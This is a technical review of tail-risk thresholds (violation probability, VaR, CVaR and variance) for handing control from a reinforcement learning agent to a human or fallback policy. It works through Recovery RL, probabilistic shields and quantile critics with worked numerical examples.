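# Tail-risk thresholds for handing control from a reinforcement learner to a human or fallback

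## What a handover rule decides, and two ways to measure tail risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trying actions and seeing what follows. At each step the agent observes the current situation (the state), picks an action and receives a reward, a number that reflects how well the step went. The environment then moves to a new state, and the process repeats. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, in each state. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onward. Most algorithms discount it by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, with γ between 0 and 1. The standard goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return.

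A policy that performs well on average can still occasionally propose a dangerous action. One safeguard is to check each proposed action before it takes effect and hand over control if the check fails. At the handover, the system withholds the agent's action and a human operator or a fallback acts instead. The fallback, used if no human takes over, may be a braking routine, an optimiser or a recovery policy trained for the purpose.

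The check needs an estimate of what the action will lead to. In reinforcement learning, this comes from a critic, a learned function of a state and an action. An ordinary critic estimates the average return. A safety critic estimates future cost (a measure of harm, where higher is worse) or the probability that the system breaks a safety limit. A distributional critic estimates the whole distribution of future return or cost. All of these estimates depend on the continuation policy, which is the policy assumed to act afterwards. For example, the consequences of a lane change depend on who drives next.

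In state s, the agent proposes action a, and the critic computes a risk score ρ(s, a). If the score exceeds a threshold, the system hands control to the human or fallback. Otherwise, it executes the agent's action and repeats the test at the next step.

*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) uses a rule of this kind for simulated driving through intersections with a blocked view. The trained agent takes the action with the highest estimated return unless the variance of the estimated returns exceeds a threshold, in which case a predefined backup policy acts. Variance measures spread in both directions, so a chance of an unusually good outcome raises it just as a chance of a crash does. Violation probability and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) depend only on the bad end of the distribution.

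### What the average leaves out

Suppose the agent can propose one of two actions. Action A costs 0 with probability 97%, 10 with probability 2% and 100 with probability 1%. Action B costs 0 with probability 90% and 12 with probability 10%. Both have a mean cost of 1.2 (0.02 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 for A and 0.1 × 12 for B), but A can cost 100, while B never costs more than 12. A critic that estimates only the mean cannot distinguish the two actions, so any threshold on the mean would trigger a handover for both or for neither.

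*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) objects to maximising the mean return in medicine because doing so can obscure rare but critical outcomes. Its system compares CVaR with thresholds to flag patients at risk, but does not transfer control. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same concern about systems that run indefinitely, where a policy with a good mean may still produce large losses with small probability.

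The percentages in the example describe chance in the outcomes themselves, so trying A another thousand times would not remove its 1% chance. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. Hoel and colleagues illustrate it with a driver approaching an intersection without a clear view, where another car may or may not come out, whatever the driver has learned. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Their example is an agent that has trained only on normal traffic and then meets a speeding driver or an accident.

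Both kinds of uncertainty matter for a handover, but a tail measure alone captures only the aleatoric kind. An agent that has tried A 100 times has a 37% chance of never having incurred the cost of 100 (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If it hasn't, A looks like the safer action, and no formula applied to those 100 outcomes will reveal the mistake. Hoel and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of networks on different samples of the data and treated disagreement among them as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Their combined agent keeps control only if the variance across outcomes and the variance across networks are both below their thresholds.

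### Violation probability and value-at-risk

The total cost of an action and what follows it is a random quantity, C. The violation probability is the probability that the system breaks a stated safety limit within a stated horizon. If the cost must stay below 10, the violation probability is P(C ≥ 10), which is 3% for A and 10% for B.

A requirement that this probability stay below a stated level is a chance constraint. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, trace the idea to the 1950s and write it as

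P(f(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

where x is the decision, ξ stands for everything left to chance, f is positive when the decision breaks the limit, and ε is the violation probability that the designer accepts. Their review concerns power grids, where the task is to search for the best x that meets the constraint. A handover rule has the lighter task of checking the one action in front of it. Even that is hard to do exactly: Geng and Xie point out that computing the probability means integrating over many random variables at once, and that simulation may be the only general method.

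A risk threshold of 5% means little until the designer states whether it covers a step or an episode. A system can break a limit at any step of an episode, and a system with several limits can break any of them. Geng and Xie call a requirement that covers all of these possible violations together a joint chance constraint. The probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so a risk of 0.1% at each of 100 steps guarantees only that the total risk is at most 10%.

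Value-at-risk (VaR) carries the same information as a violation probability, which gives the probability of exceeding a chosen cost limit. VaR instead starts from a chosen probability α, the tail mass, and gives the smallest value that C exceeds with probability at most α. At α = 5%, the VaR of A is 0, because A costs more than 0 only 3% of the time. The VaR of B is 12. Capping VaR at some cost d is the same as requiring P(C > d) ≤ α, and *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses "chance constraint" as the name for a constraint on VaR.

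VaR does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are. If A's worst cost rises from 100 to 10,000, its VaR stays at 0 and its violation probability stays at 3%. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) notes that this can hide rare, very large losses, but also keeps VaR from depending on the part of the distribution that people usually know least about.

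VaR can also miss the combined risk of several hazards. Suppose two independent hazards each have a 4% chance of a cost of 100. At α = 5%, each has a VaR of 0, so a rule that checks hazards one at a time would accept both. But the chance that at least one occurs is 7.84%, which makes their joint VaR 100.

### Conditional value-at-risk

CVaR is the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes. For A at α = 5%, the worst 5% consists of the 1% of outcomes that cost 100, the 2% that cost 10, and another 2% that cost nothing. Its CVaR is (0.01 × 100 + 0.02 × 10 + 0.02 × 0) / 0.05 = 24. For B, every outcome in the worst 5% costs 12, so the CVaR is 12.

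The 2% at zero is easy to leave out. Many texts define CVaR as the average of the costs at or above VaR, which is correct for continuous distributions but fails when there are lumps of probability. Averaging A's costs at or above its VaR of 0 gives its mean, 1.2, while averaging only the costs above 0 gives 40. Sarykalin and colleagues split the lump that straddles the boundary so that the average covers exactly the share α. For A, this puts a weight of 0.4 on the VaR of 0 and 0.6 on the average of 40 above it, which again gives 24. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2002) reach the same quantity under another name and show that it changes continuously with α. A's VaR, by contrast, jumps from 0 to 10 as α drops below 3%.

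Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, worked on financial portfolios and found a formula that gives CVaR without computing VaR beforehand:

CVaR_α(C) = min over b of { b + E[(C − b)₊] / α }

Here (C − b)₊ is the amount by which the cost exceeds b, or zero if it does not. Raising b by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by P(C > b)/α times as much. The sum therefore falls as long as P(C > b) is greater than α, and its minimum is at the VaR, the smallest b for which P(C > b) is at most α. For A, only 3% of outcomes lie above 0, so the minimum is at b = 0 and the formula gives 0 + 1.2/0.05 = 24. For B, 10% of outcomes lie above b until b reaches 12, where none do, so the minimum is at b = 12 and the formula gives 12.

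Their 1999 proof assumes a continuous distribution. Their 2002 follow-up, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extends the theory to distributions in which single outcomes can have positive probability, as examples like A and B require. The formula also works on samples, with the expectation replaced by an average over simulated outcomes and the result minimised over b. Acerbi and Tasche prove that a cruder method, averaging the worst share α of a sample, converges to the right value as the sample grows. With 200 simulated continuations and α = 5%, that method averages ten outcomes.

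CVaR also handles the two hazards above. Each has a CVaR of 80 at α = 5%, and the pair has a CVaR of about 103, well under the sum of 160. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the CVaR of combined losses never exceeds the sum of their separate CVaRs, so checking each hazard separately gives a valid but loose upper bound on the total CVaR.

### From a CVaR limit to a probability limit

A cap on CVaR brings a cap on probability with it. Suppose CVaR_α(C) ≤ d. VaR never exceeds CVaR, so VaR is at most d too. The cost exceeds VaR with probability at most α, and therefore

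CVaR_α(C) ≤ d implies P(C > d) ≤ α.

The reverse does not hold. Action A costs more than 20 only 1% of the time, below the 5% limit, but its CVaR is 24. If its worst cost were 10,000, the probability would still be 1%, but the CVaR would be 2,004. The inequality must also be strict, because B has a CVaR of exactly 12 and never costs more than that, but it costs exactly 12 a tenth of the time.

One rule could hand over when the CVaR at α = 5% exceeds a threshold of 20, and the other when the probability of a cost of 10 or more exceeds a threshold of 5%.

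| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| VaR at α = 5% | 0 | 12 |
| CVaR at α = 5% | 24 | 12 |
| Probability of a cost of 10 or more | 3% | 10% |
| CVaR rule, threshold 20 | hand over | agent acts |
| Probability rule, threshold 5% | agent acts | hand over |

The rules disagree on both actions. This does not contradict the implication, because a CVaR of at most 20 guarantees the 5% bound only for costs above 20, and B has none. A designer who wants the CVaR rule to guarantee that bound for costs of 10 or more must set its threshold below 10. The rule then hands over on B, but also on A, whose 3% violation probability was already acceptable. A CVaR rule strict enough to enforce a probability limit will usually hand over more often than the limit requires.

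Whether A and B differ in CVaR also depends on the tail mass α. At α = 1%, the CVaR is 100 for A and 12 for B, but at α = 10% it is 12 for both.

Chow and colleagues recommend VaR where there is a well-defined failure state, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, and CVaR where bad events are improbable but their cost could still be large. A simple calculation supports this. If every failure costs the same amount K and happens with probability p, the CVaR is K × p/α for p up to α, and K for any larger p. Below α, CVaR therefore ranks actions the same way as the violation probability. At α = 5%, however, a 6% chance of failure and a 60% chance have the same CVaR. VaR and CVaR also rank actions the same way when costs are normally distributed with equal means. At α = 5%, the VaR is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean and the CVaR is 2.06, so the action with the wider spread is worse on both.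 CVaR adds information when the severity of failures varies a lot, as with A.

Studies also differ in what C covers. Chow and colleagues discount future costs in their CVaR problem but not in their chance-constrained one, arguing that in engineering a later threat often matters as much as a present one. They also constrain a whole policy from its starting state, during training, whereas a handover rule applies the measure to one proposed action in the state the agent has reached. Wang and colleagues measure the tail of single-period cost in steady state. As they note, that measure cannot distinguish isolated bad periods from a run of them, a difference that would matter to a human waiting to take over.

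### Which tail, and which α

CVaR averages the worst outcomes, which are in the upper tail when a paper measures costs and in the lower tail when it measures returns. If the return is Z = −C, the average of the worst 5% of returns is minus the average of the worst 5% of costs, so "hand over when CVaR exceeds 20" becomes "hand over when CVaR falls below −20". *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) rewrites a ceiling on CVaR as a floor on a negated CVaR to fit a method built for rewards.

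The level is a worse trap, because the same letter can stand for the tail or for its complement.

| Work | Quantity | Tail averaged | Notation for the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | loss | upper | β = 0.95 |
| Sarykalin and colleagues | loss | upper | α = 0.95 |
| Chow and colleagues | cost | upper | α = 0.95 |
| Wang and colleagues | cost of one period | upper | φ = 0.95 |
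| Acerbi and Tasche | profit | lower, then sign reversed | α = 0.05 |
| Hoel and colleagues | return | lower | α = 0.05 |
| Killian and colleagues | return | lower | α = 0.05 |

Notation can be confusing even within a single paper. Chow and colleagues describe CVaR as the average of the worst "α-fraction" of losses, but their formula divides by 1 − α. They also use α for the confidence level and β for the cost limit in their CVaR constraint, but α for the cost limit and β for the permitted probability in their chance constraint. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes its definition of VaR from the same source, again with α as the confidence level.

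If code that expects a confidence level is given 0.05, it averages the worst 95% of outcomes instead of the worst 5%, with no error message. Both A and B then score 1.26, so a threshold of 20 never triggers a handover. If the code averages the wrong tail of the costs, both score 0, again with no error message.

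## Handing over when a violation is too probable

The most direct tail-risk rule hands over control when the agent's action is too likely to lead to a safety violation. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) applies such a rule to robots that are still learning their task. The agent is a task policy trained only to maximise reward, and the fallback is a recovery policy trained only to reduce risk. A safety critic scores each proposed action, and the score determines which policy acts.

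### Recovery RL step by step

A critic cannot learn to predict crashes from data without crashes, so Thananjeyan and colleagues collected examples of crashes before the agent started learning. In a simulated navigation task, they placed the agent at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. This gave 8,000 transitions (records of a state, an action and the next state), of which 455 contained a violation. The examples do not need to show how to complete the task, so they could also come from other tasks in the same environment.

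The critic first trains on these examples. Let c be 1 if state s breaks the safety limit and 0 if it does not. The critic's value is

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action taken there, and γ_risk is a discount factor for risk, separate from the one for rewards. An episode ends at the first violation, so a violating state has a value of exactly 1 and nothing after it counts. In a safe state, the value is γ_risk times the expected value one step later. Applying the formula repeatedly shows that a violation k steps ahead adds γ_risk^k times its probability. The critic is a neural network, and training moves its output for each recorded transition towards the right-hand side of the formula. As a precaution, Thananjeyan and colleagues trained two such networks and used the higher estimate.

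The recovery policy takes over when Q_risk for the task policy's proposed action exceeds the threshold, ε_risk. The task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action whose Q_risk is within the threshold. Because Q_risk depends on the action as well as the state, the recovery policy can take over before the agent takes a dangerous action. A score for the state alone would trigger a handover only once the agent had reached a dangerous state.

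Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two kinds of recovery policy. The model-free policy is a network trained to output the action with the lowest Q_risk. The model-based policy learns to predict the next state and searches at each step for a sequence of actions with a low total Q_risk. Both keep training alongside the critic while the agent learns its task.

A handover complicates the agent's training. Suppose the task policy proposes a left turn and the recovery policy turns right instead. If the task policy trains on the right turn and its result, it gets no feedback on the left turn and may keep proposing it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel the record, pairing the proposed left turn with the result of the right turn. The task policy then learns that proposing left in this state leads wherever the fallback takes the robot, as if the fallback were part of the environment. When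 they removed relabelling in one of their tasks, the agent rarely succeeded.

The critic and the recovery policy still train on the executed action, because relabelled data would make the left turn look as safe as the right turn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, also recommends training a critic on the executed action when a safety module can replace the agent's choice.

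### Which continuation policy the critic assumes

Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic on the combined policy, in which the task policy acts when its proposed action passes the test and the recovery policy acts otherwise. The combined policy is the one that runs, so the critic should predict its violations.

The estimated violation probability can be much higher for the agent alone than for the agent combined with the recovery policy. Suppose an action takes a robot close to a ledge, where it would fall half the time under the task policy alone. If the recovery policy can take over at the next step and prevent nine out of ten of those falls, the violation probability is 50% for the agent alone and 5% for the combined policy. With a threshold of 20% and no discounting, a critic for the agent alone triggers a handover immediately. A critic for the combined policy allows the action because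 its estimate already includes the later takeover.

The combined estimate gives the agent more freedom, but it is valid only while the recovery policy works as well as it did in the training data. It also depends on the threshold, because a lower threshold brings in the recovery policy earlier, which changes the risk the critic must estimate. The critic therefore has to keep training as the two policies change.

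Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, had already used the same recursion, but their system discards actions whose estimated risk is above the threshold and draws from the rest, so control never leaves the agent. They also explain that if the training data include runs of a random policy from early in learning, the critic can judge even a cautious action dangerous because reckless actions followed it. They therefore trained the critic on runs in which it was already filtering the actions.

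Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained their critic on a policy that acts at random. In simulated robot navigation, this critic led to more reward and fewer violations than a critic for the recovery policy alone. It also beat a rule based on the distance to the nearest obstacle. They attribute its advantage over the recovery policy's critic to its risk estimates, which fell evenly with distance from an obstacle, unlike the recovery policy's. They did not test a critic for the combined policy, so their result does not settle whether Recovery RL's choice is worse. It does show that a critic can usefully trigger handovers even if it greatly overestimates the risk of the system that will run.

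### How well Recovery RL worked

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the whole rule, including the handover and the learned fallback, in six simulated domains. Three were navigation tasks, one was a maze that the agent saw only through images, and two required a robot to lift a block without toppling others. In one of the block tasks, the robot also had to avoid a moving arm.

Recovery RL compares its method with five earlier safe-learning methods, which put the safety requirement into the agent's own training as a constraint or a penalty. Four of the five used the same pre-trained critic as Recovery RL, so differences in results from those four come mainly from how each method used the critic's risk estimate.

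The main measure was the number of task successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each to avoid division by zero. Over ten runs per method, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, depending on the domain. The model-based recovery policy did much better than the model-free one on the block tasks.

In the physical test, a surgical robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio was 3 times that of the next best method. However, each method had only three runs, and the only alternatives tested were one of the five baselines and a learner with no safety constraint.

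The ratio is a convenient summary, but it doesn't show the balance between success and safety. A method with 100 successes and 10 violations scores 9.2, while one with 10 successes and no violations scores 11. The ratio also leaves out the handover rate, so a high score does not show how much of the work the agent did itself.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also varied the threshold on the first block task while keeping γ_risk fixed. Violations stayed fairly low and task performance held up over a range of thresholds, whereas the penalty-based alternatives were more sensitive to the size of their penalty. Pre-training mattered more than the choice of threshold, and performance fell sharply without it. However, 1,000 recorded transitions were enough to do well in a task where the main experiments used 20,000.

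Most violations in the ordinary maze and the first block task happened while the recovery policy was already in control, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had not averted it. On the robot, the recovery policy was never in control when a violation occurred, which suggests missed handovers.

### What discounting does to "probability"

Q_risk is a discounted probability, and it equals the ordinary probability of a violation only if γ_risk is 1. With γ_risk = 0.8, a violation that is certain to happen in ten steps scores 0.8^10 = 0.107, so the action passes if the threshold is 0.2. A 13% chance of a violation at the next step gives the same score (0.8 × 0.134 = 0.107), so the score does not distinguish a small immediate risk from a certain later violation. We can interpret the score as the probability of a violation before a random deadline that has a 20% chance of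 arriving at each step.

The system repeats the test at every step, so a violation that passes when it is ten steps away will trigger a handover when it is seven steps away, where it scores 0.21. If the critic estimates risk under the agent's policy alone, seven steps may leave the fallback enough time. But if it estimates risk under the combined policy, as in Recovery RL, a violation is certain only if it will happen despite every later handover. Only an immediate handover could have prevented it, but the discount lowered the score enough for the action to pass the test.

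The table below lists the settings that Thananjeyan and colleagues used. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the largest number of steps k for which γ_risk^k is still above the threshold.

| Task | Recovery policy | γ_risk | ε_risk | Farthest certain violation that triggers a handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | both kinds | 0.80 | 0.30 | 5 steps |
| Navigation 2 | both kinds | 0.65 | 0.20 | 3 steps |
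| Maze | both kinds | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2 steps |
| Block lifting | model-free | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 steps |
| Block lifting | model-based | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps |
| Block lifting, moving arm | model-free | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps |
| Block lifting, moving arm | model-based | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 steps |
| Maze from images | model-free | 0.65 | 0.10 | 5 steps |
| Maze from images | model-based | 0.60 | 0.05 | 5 steps |
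| Surgical robot | model-free | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps |

A threshold on Q_risk means little without the discount factor. The robot's rule responds to a certain violation from five steps away and the first block task's model-based rule from six, even though the robot's threshold is 0.05 and the block task's is 0.35. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the threshold and discount factor for each task to maximise the ratio of successes to violations, so neither represents a level of risk that someone had judged acceptable in advance.

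An accurate score still limits the ordinary probability over a short horizon. Every violation within H steps counts for at least γ_risk^H, and therefore

P(violation within H steps) ≤ Q_risk / γ_risk^H.

With γ_risk = 0.8 and a score of 0.2, the probability of a violation is at most 39% over three steps and 95% over seven. For eight steps or more, the formula gives no useful limit. To guarantee at most 5% over ten steps, the designer would have to set the threshold at 0.0054. The discounted score is never higher than the probability that a violation ever occurs, so with an accurate critic, discounting can cause missed handovers, judged by that probability, but never false ones.

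Slow risks cause a different problem. The next table compares the case where a violation is certain in ten steps with one where the policy has a 0.1% chance of a violation at every step.

| Measure | Certain violation in ten steps | 0.1% risk at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the next step | 0% | 0.1% |
| Probability within ten steps | 100% | 1.0% |
| Probability over a 1,000-step episode | 100% | 63% |
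| Q_risk with γ_risk = 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.004 |
| Q_risk with γ_risk = 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.090 |

A 20% threshold on the next-step probability would stop neither policy. On the ten-step probability, it would stop only the first. On the episode probability, it would stop both, but it would trigger a handover from the second policy at nearly every step until late in the episode. Almost all of that policy's estimated risk comes from its later actions, so even a harmless action would exceed the threshold. A longer horizon includes more of the risk but makes it harder to tell which action is responsible.

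Thananjeyan and colleagues saw a similar effect in their critics. Raising γ_risk helped the critics detect obstacles earlier, but raising it too far gave high scores to so many states that safe and unsafe ones became hard to tell apart.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, retested Recovery RL on two simulated driving tasks with a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.1, so a violation that is certain to happen triggers a handover up to 229 steps ahead. Recovery RL did poorly on a task with a speed limit. In the results table, it had violations in 43% of steps, against 6% for a method that trains the agent under a constraint, though the paper's text gives around 10% for Recovery RL. On the other task, driving among traffic, Recovery RL had the highest success rate of the five methods (78%), but it had violations in 5% of steps, against 2% for the constrained method.

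This is weaker performance than in the original study, but besides changing the discount, Zhang and colleagues skipped pre-training and let episodes continue after a violation. They suspect that errors in the critic were the main problem, and the original study had already found that pre-training was critical.

### Computing the probability from a model

A designer who knows how the environment behaves can calculate the violation probability instead of training a critic. A shield is a module that blocks or replaces unsafe actions before they take effect. Probabilistic shields use a model of the environment to calculate how likely each action is to lead to a violation. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability that a system meets a requirement over a finite or infinite horizon. For example, the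 requirement might be that the agent does not reach an unsafe position within 30 steps.

For a fixed horizon and a known continuation policy, we can compute the probability of a violation by working backwards from the end of the horizon. Let P_k(s) be the probability of a violation within k steps from state s. If s already breaks the limit, P_k(s) is 1 for every k. For any other state, P_0(s) is 0, and for larger k, P_k(s) is the average of P_(k−1) over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. This recursion resembles the critic's, but it counts down the remaining steps instead of applying a discount.

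Suppose a robot on open floor has a 10% chance per step of moving to the edge of a stairwell. At the edge, it has a 20% chance of falling at the next step and otherwise returns to open floor. The agent proposes an action that leads to the edge. From there, the robot can fall at the next step (20%), or return to open floor, come back to the edge and then fall (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.6%). The probability of a fall within four steps, counting the proposed action, is 21.6%. A perfectly accurate critic with γ_risk = 0.8 would score the action at 0.157. With a threshold of 0.2, the shield would block the action but the critic would allow it.

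The result means exactly what the designer specified, provided that the model is right. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a shield for requirements of this type, which limit the probability of reaching forbidden states. Getting the model is difficult. It can be abstract and cover only what matters for safety, but someone still has to write it down or estimate it. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose a learned critic partly because the dynamics and constraints often can't be described exactly when the agent's input is an image.

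Recent work tries to relax this requirement by learning the model, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *RECREG* (2026) combines an estimated model with a recovery-based shield. It tests the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed horizon and bounds the error from estimating the model. If that error were at most 2 percentage points, a designer who wanted a true limit of 5% could hand over whenever the estimate exceeded 3%. The lower threshold causes some false handovers, but it includes an explicit margin for estimation error, which Recovery RL's threshold does not.

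Lin, Yüksel and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching*, point out that an earlier probabilistic shield gave no guarantee in the early stages of learning. Their system provides one from the first episode by choosing at random, before each episode, between a policy designed to meet the requirement and the learning agent. At first, it always chooses the designed policy. It then estimates from earlier trials how reliable that policy is and adjusts the odds of choosing it.

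The guarantee therefore applies to a whole episode, and it requires some prior knowledge of which transitions are possible and which are very likely. If the designed policy met the requirement 98% of the time and the target were 90%, it would have to run at least 92% of episodes to meet the target even if the agent always failed (0.90/0.98 = 0.918). But once the agent is running an episode, no risk check on its individual actions returns control to the designed policy.

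### Later changes to the critic and the test

Recovery RL uses violations recorded in the environment where the agent will work. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) instead used records from related environments with different dynamics, such as simulated walking robots in which different joints had lost power. It trained the critic by meta-learning, which looks for initial parameters from which a few updates on new data will give accurate estimates. It then adapted the critic using a much smaller dataset from the new environment before the agent began its task.

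Across five simulated domains, this cut violations by up to half. The gains were largest on two walking and running tasks. On the navigation tasks, pooling all the data without meta-learning did nearly as well. Luo and colleagues kept the handover test unchanged, with γ_risk = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.1 in most tasks. The adapted critic starts pessimistic, which they consider useful because it prevents violations early on. Its risk estimates then fall as it trains on the behaviour of the combined system.

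The critic in *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) uses the same recursion but also estimates its own epistemic uncertainty, and the system hands over control if either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold. Hoel and colleagues had paired two conditions similarly, but needed an ensemble of networks to measure the uncertainty. *SEVI* gets both estimates from one pass through one network, which matters for a robot that has to react quickly.

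For each state and action, the network outputs a predicted risk, an estimate of the noise in its training targets and a measure of how much evidence supports the prediction. The epistemic variance is the noise variance divided by the evidence. Training penalises high evidence when the prediction is wrong. An action unlike anything in the data should then get a low evidence value and trigger a handover, even if its predicted risk is low.

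Shithil and Liu set both thresholds on held-out data. They train the recovery policy on recordings of a human steering the robot away from near-failures. Unlike Recovery RL, their system trains the task policy on the actions the robot executed, without relabelling them. In tests on two simulated manipulation tasks and a real robot inserting a USB plug, they report 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than with recovery-based safe learning. That comparison covers the whole system, so it does not isolate the effect of the uncertainty test.

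*SEVI*'s risk score is further from a literal probability because the critic predicts log-odds and then converts them back. Suppose an action leads to a state with a risk of 0.8 one time in ten and otherwise to a state with a risk of 0.01. The average risk is 0.089, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 0.018, so rare dangers can score too low. Setting the threshold on held-out data can compensate for this on average, but the threshold is then a cut-off for a score rather than a tolerated probability of violation.

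Other changes keep the same test and train the agent to trigger it less often. Wang, Yuan and Ren noticed that their robot could get stuck when its target lay behind an obstacle. The task policy drove it towards the obstacle and the recovery policy drove it back, so it stayed at the edge of the risky zone. They rewarded the task policy for proposing actions similar to the recovery policy's when risk was high. When the task policy ran without the recovery policy after training, its average cost was 4.3 or 5.8, depending on the version of the reward, compared with 8.0 without the added reward. Task reward fell by about 5%.

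*SafeExplorer* (2026) also accounts for whether the fallback is likely to succeed from the state where it takes over. Its agent triggered recovery between 2.1 and 4.2 times less often than a variant trained without this condition. On a simulated four-legged robot with an unreliable fallback, recovery succeeded after 91.3% of handovers, compared with 70.4% for the variant. On two other robots with reliable fallbacks, the success rates were about the same. These figures come from one representative training run per robot and method, so they don't show how much results vary between runs.

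## Handing over when the worst outcomes are too costly

Recovery RL's critic estimates one number per action, the discounted probability of a violation. That is enough when all violations are equally bad, but CVaR also depends on how bad the worst outcomes are. A CVaR test therefore needs a critic that learns the distribution of future cost or return, usually as a set of quantiles.

### Learning the tail from quantiles

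The quantile of the return at level τ is the smallest value that the return stays at or below with probability at least τ. Lim and Malik, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022), use a critic with 100 outputs for each action, at levels 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. Because they work with returns, the worst outcomes are at the low end. The output at level τ trains on the quantile loss

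ρ_τ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|u| if u < 0

where u is a target return minus the output. At τ = 0.05, an output that is 10 too high adds 9.5 to the loss, but one that is 10 too low adds only 0.5. Raising the output slightly increases the loss by 1 − τ per unit for every target below it and reduces it by τ for every target above it. The two effects cancel when a share τ of the targets lies below the output, which makes it the quantile at level τ.

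The training data contain single steps, not whole distributions, so the critic builds its targets from its own outputs for the next state. If a step earns reward r and leads to state s′, the targets are r + γθ_j(s′, a′), where θ_j is the critic's jth output and a′ is the continuation policy's next action. Training compares each of the 100 outputs with each of the 100 targets and averages the 10,000 losses.

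The CVaR is then the average of the lowest outputs. Action A from the earlier example costs 100 with probability 1%, 10 with probability 2% and otherwise nothing. If the critic is perfectly accurate, its five lowest outputs are −100, −10, −10, 0 and 0. Their average is −24, which is the exact CVaR at α = 5% with the sign reversed. With only 20 outputs, the worst 5% would be a single output of −10 at level 0.025, and the estimate would leave out the possible cost of 100.

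An implicit quantile network, which Dabney and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids the fixed grid by taking τ as an extra input and outputting the quantile at that level. Hoel and colleagues train theirs on 32 random levels for the predictions and 32 for the targets. They also use a squared error instead of an absolute one when the error is small, which makes training smoother. To estimate CVaR, the designer draws levels between 0 and α and averages the outputs. Killian and colleagues instead draw 1,000 levels from the whole range, sort the outputs and average the lowest share α, which is 50 outputs at α = 5%. Both methods can sample the tail as finely as the designer likes, but the accuracy of the estimates still depends on how many rare outcomes the training data contain.

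### CVaR triggers and variance triggers

Hoel and colleagues learn the whole distribution but decide when to hand over based on its variance. The table uses three actions to show how this differs from a CVaR trigger, with CVaR expressed as a cost.

| Possible returns | Variance | CVaR at α = 5% | Variance rule, threshold 10 | CVaR rule, threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (90%) or +12 (10%) | 13 | 0 | hand over | agent acts |
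| 0 (90%) or −12 (10%) | 13 | 12 | hand over | hand over |
| −50 for certain | 0 | 50 | agent acts | hand over |

The variance rule hands over control unnecessarily on the first action, which can only do better than expected. It fails to hand over on the third, because a certain loss has no variance.

Returns in driving often vary for harmless reasons. Hoel and colleagues' simulated truck earns 10 for crossing an intersection, and each second of delay multiplies that reward by 0.95. Suppose the truck is equally likely to cross in 10 seconds or in 30, with no chance of a collision. The standard deviation of its return is 1.9, so the strictest threshold they tried, a standard deviation of 1, would trigger a handover solely because the waiting time is uncertain.

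Variance works better when the spread in returns comes mostly from danger. In one test situation, a car approaches slowly behind another that has just turned, and the agent driving the truck estimates that the second car will probably turn too. Crossing immediately has the highest mean return but a small chance of a collision. The variance of its return is 12, so any threshold below 12 makes the truck stop and avoids the crash.

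A variance rule can also miss a danger because of which quantiles it uses. Hoel and colleagues compute the variance from 32 evenly spaced quantile levels, the lowest of which is 1/32, or about 3.1%. Action A's bad outcomes have a combined probability of 3%, so they fall below the lowest level, and the computed variance would be zero even with a perfect critic.

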